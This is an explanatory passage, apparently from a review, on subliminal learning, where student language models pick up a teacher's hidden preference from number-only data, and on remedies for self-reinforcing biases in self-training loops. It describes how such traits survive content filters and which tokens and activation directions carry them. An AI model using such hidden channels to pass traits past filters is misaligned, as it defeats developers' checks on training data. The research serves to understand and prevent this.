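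Removing every visible example of a preference may still not be enough, because a student model can pick up its teacher's preference from data that doesn't mention it. Cloud and colleagues first reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated that experiment on open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. As in Yanagisawa and colleagues' runs, the teacher was a copy of the student instructed to love a particular animal. The teacher continued lists of three-digit numbers, and the student trained on 10,000 lists that contained only numbers and separators. They then asked the student 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal was, 100 times each. In many settings, the student named the teacher's animal far more often than before training.

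Cloud and colleagues explained this with an argument about the student's first training step. Let *d*_T be the change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait. Let *J* record how strongly each output on the training prompts responds to each parameter at the shared starting point. To a first approximation, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by *J d*_T. A small gradient step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's parameters by

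$$d_S=\eta\,J^{\top}J\,d_T,\qquad\text{so}\qquad d_T\cdot d_S=\eta\,\lVert J\,d_T\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves against the direction of the teacher's change, whatever the prompts are about. If that change affects the outputs at all, the student moves partly in the same direction.

The AKG decomposition gives an intuition for why the student's initial model matters. Suppose training the teacher raises its log-odds for "owl" by 1, and the choice of "owl" has a similarity of −0.2 with the choice of some digit. The teacher's log-odds for that digit then fall by 0.2. When the student copies this fall, its log-odds for "owl" change by −0.2 × −0.2, or +0.04. A similarity of +0.2 would give the same result, because the change is multiplied by the same similarity twice and the sign cancels. If the student started from a different initial model, its similarity could have the opposite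 sign to the teacher's, and the student would then move away from the trait.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) applies learning dynamics to a simpler version of the experiment. The teacher is trained to classify handwritten digits. It also has extra outputs that are not trained directly and change only because they share the network's inner layers. A student trained to match those extra outputs on random noise gains some of the teacher's ability to classify digits, without training on any digit images or labels.

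The argument guarantees only the direction of the first step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps may stop following the teacher's change, especially if the teacher has moved far from the shared starting point. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) tracks a small digit classifier during training over 100 random seeds and attributes the transfer to gradient alignment that lasts well beyond the first step.

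### When subliminal learning fails

In language models, the effect depends heavily on the training setup. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, where a setting called the rank determines the number of added parameters. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B answered "wolf" after training on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. Before training, it answered "wolf" 8.9% of the time.

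| System prompt in training → in the test | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default → the same | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 22.0% |
| Qwen's default → none | 11.4% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.8% | 10.7% |
| ChatGPT-style → the same | 61.0% | 97.9% | 95.7% | 36.0% | 17.9% |
| ChatGPT-style → Qwen's default | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.6% |

The effect peaks at a middle LoRA rank, mostly vanishes when the system prompt changes, and disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the model's parameters. They therefore call it a fragile artifact of LoRA. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) also found no effect from full finetuning in three models. They found none with plain gradient descent either, because a few parameters with very large gradients outweighed the weak signal from the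 trait. Adam prevented this by scaling each parameter's update separately.

LoRA may not be the whole explanation. In small networks, the effect occurs with ordinary gradient descent. Cloud and colleagues also found it consistently in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models finetuned through OpenAI's service, whose training method isn't public. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that the strength of transfer varied substantially across 30 traits, and that related traits consistently formed clusters. A developer who checks only the trait they filtered out could therefore miss a change in a related one.

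Training data may still carry a teacher's traits even if the student doesn't change. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) found that Llama 3 students hardly changed, although an optimization method could roughly reconstruct the teacher's instructions from the same data. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) found that a trait that reached the first student weakened slowly over several generations but was still present in later students. The paper also cites work in which ordinary language carried a trait between different model architectures, which number lists had mostly failed to do.

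Self-training loops meet the main condition for subliminal learning, because after a reset the new model has the same starting point as the model that wrote the data. The habit could therefore survive a text filter, though probably in a weaker form. A more direct remedy is to suppress the trait while the teacher writes. Blank and colleagues found that the instruction to love an animal acts mostly by shifting the teacher's activations in one direction, much like a persona vector. When they removed that direction during data generation, students acquired almost none of the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) describes a small fraction of tokens that carry most of the signal and could also be targeted. At these positions, a teacher without the trait would have chosen a different token, and earlier work eliminated the effect by excluding them from training. Both methods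 require the developer to know the trait and to have a version of the model without it for comparison. For a natural self-bias, the closest substitute may be the same model instructed to avoid the habit.

### Feedback from outside the model

If the bias comes from the model's own judgment, the developer can use a different evaluator. Xu and colleagues used InstructScore in their translation test, a separate model that compares a translation with a human reference. Its feedback to the translating model included the location, type and severity of each error, but not how to correct it.

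With feedback based on human translations, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini all improved their translations over five revisions and showed less bias than with self-feedback. In the diabetic mice example, the human rating rose from −11 to −1 in two revisions, whereas it had stayed at −11 with self-feedback. The experiment didn't involve training the models, and the feedback relied on a human translation of every sentence. A developer with such translations could also train on them directly.

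When a program can check the answer, no reference text is needed. In Ren and colleagues' interaction phase, checking each rule externally worked better than having the model check it. But a program checks only what it is written to test, and filtering for correct answers can still strengthen a format if answers in that format happen to be correct more often.

A judge from another model family is the usual choice for open-ended text. It shouldn't recognize the model's writing as its own, but it may still favour text from models related to it. Xu and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that this could happen between models of the same family or when one model was trained on another's output, as with Vicuna and GPT-4. Blank and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They shifted a model's activations along its own direction for a trait and measured whether this helped it predict text from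 another model with the same trait. The shift helped in every setting when both models were versions of OLMo 3, but it made predictions worse when OLMo predicted numbers written by Qwen. Related models thus seem to share patterns that unrelated ones don't, although predicting text is different from preferring it.

Models from different developers can still be related. For example, DeepSeek's pretraining data contained many answers from OpenAI's models. Even two unrelated judges can both prefer long answers. Before relying on a new judge, a developer can test it on pairs of equally good answers that differ only in the trait it may favor, such as length.

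### Changing what the selection rewards

Wang, Cai and colleagues kept the model's own samples but changed how they chose among them. For each news prompt, the model wrote at least four continuations, and each received a score of

$$R=r_1+3\,r_2$$

where *r*₁ is a fluency score between 0 and 1. The second term, *r*₂, is +1 if the continuation is similar enough to the human-written one and −1 if it isn't. A continuation that passes the similarity test gains 6 points over one that fails, while fluency can make a difference of at most 1. Fluency therefore matters only between continuations that both pass or both fail.

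The team combined this with reweighting, taking extra continuations of left-leaning articles so that these made up a larger share of the training data than left-leaning articles did of the prompts. They compared the method on Qwen2.5-1.5B with three simpler ways of selecting samples and with accumulating data. It limited bias best on news, under both continual and reset training, and came second to accumulation on the creativity test.

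The similarity test selects samples by comparing them with human text, so the developer needs a human continuation and several model samples for every prompt. Training on the human continuations kept the bias fairly stable in the same study, so the method makes most sense when the developer can compare samples with human text but can't train on it, for example for licensing reasons. The reweighting also requires knowing which group's share is shrinking, and the researchers warn that badly chosen rules could introduce new biases.

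A simpler experiment from the same study used DPO on pairs chosen only for fluency. Over three rounds of continual training with a shifting mix of prompts, the right-leaning share fell from 63.1% to 61.3%, while text quality rose from 2.28 to 2.50 out of 3. With 1,000 test articles, the standard error is about 1.5 points, so the fall could be noise. With a fixed set of prompts, the share rose to 67.6% in the second round before dropping to 64.6%. This experiment is the closest available comparison with the continual DPO of Roe and colleagues, where traits grew reliably because the labels always favoured the newest model. The comparison suggests that continual DPO need not amplify a bias if the labels don't favour it, although the two studies used different models and traits.

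### Limiting what training can change

Resetting the model before each round mostly stopped planted traits from growing and made natural biases level off. Roe and colleagues therefore suggest limiting how many DPO rounds build on one another. However, a reset also discards what the model learned in earlier rounds. Wang, Cai and colleagues note that a developer may be unable to repeat that training if the licence for the original data has expired or users have had their data deleted.

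A penalty for moving away from a reference model preserves more of that learning, but it restrains a habit only weakly. Developers usually measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average amount by which the trained model's log-probability for its own responses exceeds the reference model's. If only the choice of length changes, going from 60% to 80% long answers gives a divergence of

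$$0.8\log\frac{0.8}{0.6}+0.2\log\frac{0.2}{0.4}\approx 0.09$$

That is less than 0.0005 per token over a 200-token answer. A penalty weak enough to let the model improve its wording would hardly discourage such a small change.

Updating the reference each round weakens the restraint further. If the model moves from 60% to 80% in five steps of 4 points, each with a new reference, the five divergences add up to only about 0.02. Roe and colleagues updated the reference this way in their continual DPO. The strength of the penalty affected how much a trait grew, but the trait grew across a wide range of settings. They doubt that such a penalty can prevent slow drift in broad habits, and they propose supplementing it by alternating DPO with SFT on a fixed, curated dataset. Keeping the original model as the reference throughout would at least make the penalty apply to the total change.

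To reduce squeezing, the developer can instead use rejected responses that the model might plausibly have written. This means either sampling them from the current model, which requires new judgments every round, or first running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses. Neither method helps if the labels favour the habit. Roe and colleagues used pairs of responses from the model and its earlier versions, and the traits still grew.

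### How long the tests ran

Few of these remedies have faced the conditions in which amplification is most worrying, namely many rounds of continual training with selection.

| Remedy | Longest test in a training loop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adding human data or accumulating old data | Ten generations | Usually slower growth, with conflicting reports for GPT-2 |
| Sampling at temperature 1 | Ten generations | Kept more structure in one study, but bias grew in another |
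| Filtering out visible examples | No separate test | OpenAI combined it with other changes |
| Feedback from outside the model | None, only five revisions of a text | Less overrating and better translations |
| Reward-guided sampling with reweighting | Three rounds on news, five on creativity | First and second of five methods |
| DPO pairs chosen for fluency alone | Three rounds | No consistent growth |
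| Reset training | Twenty cycles | Planted traits mostly persisted or faded |
| Penalty for distance from a reference | Several cycles of continual DPO | Traits grew in many settings |
| SFT on both responses before DPO | One round | Better answers, but no measurement of a habit |
| Curated SFT between DPO rounds | None | Proposal only |

### When amplification is wanted

Training is often meant to strengthen a model's existing preferences. Suppose each question has one right and one wrong answer. The model gives the right answer 60% of the time on 70% of the questions, and 40% of the time on the rest, so its accuracy is 54%. If training makes it always give the answer it was already more likely to give, accuracy rises to 70%. A remedy that kept every probability unchanged would also keep accuracy at 54%.

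This gain comes with a loss on the other 30% of questions, where the model no longer gives the right answer at all. Checking answers against an answer key avoids this loss because it makes the right answer more likely on every question where the model sometimes finds it. This is also amplification, but in the direction the task requires.

The developer can then correct the side effects separately. If a correctness filter keeps long answers 1.2 times as often as short ones, discarding one in six of the correct long answers returns long answers to their original 60% share and removes about 11% of all correct answers. Whether this is worthwhile depends on why long answers are correct more often. The model loses little if the extra length is padding that happens to accompany good solutions. But if the extra length consists of reasoning steps that help the model reach the answer, the preference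 for long answers isn't a self-bias, and balancing the lengths would make the model less accurate.
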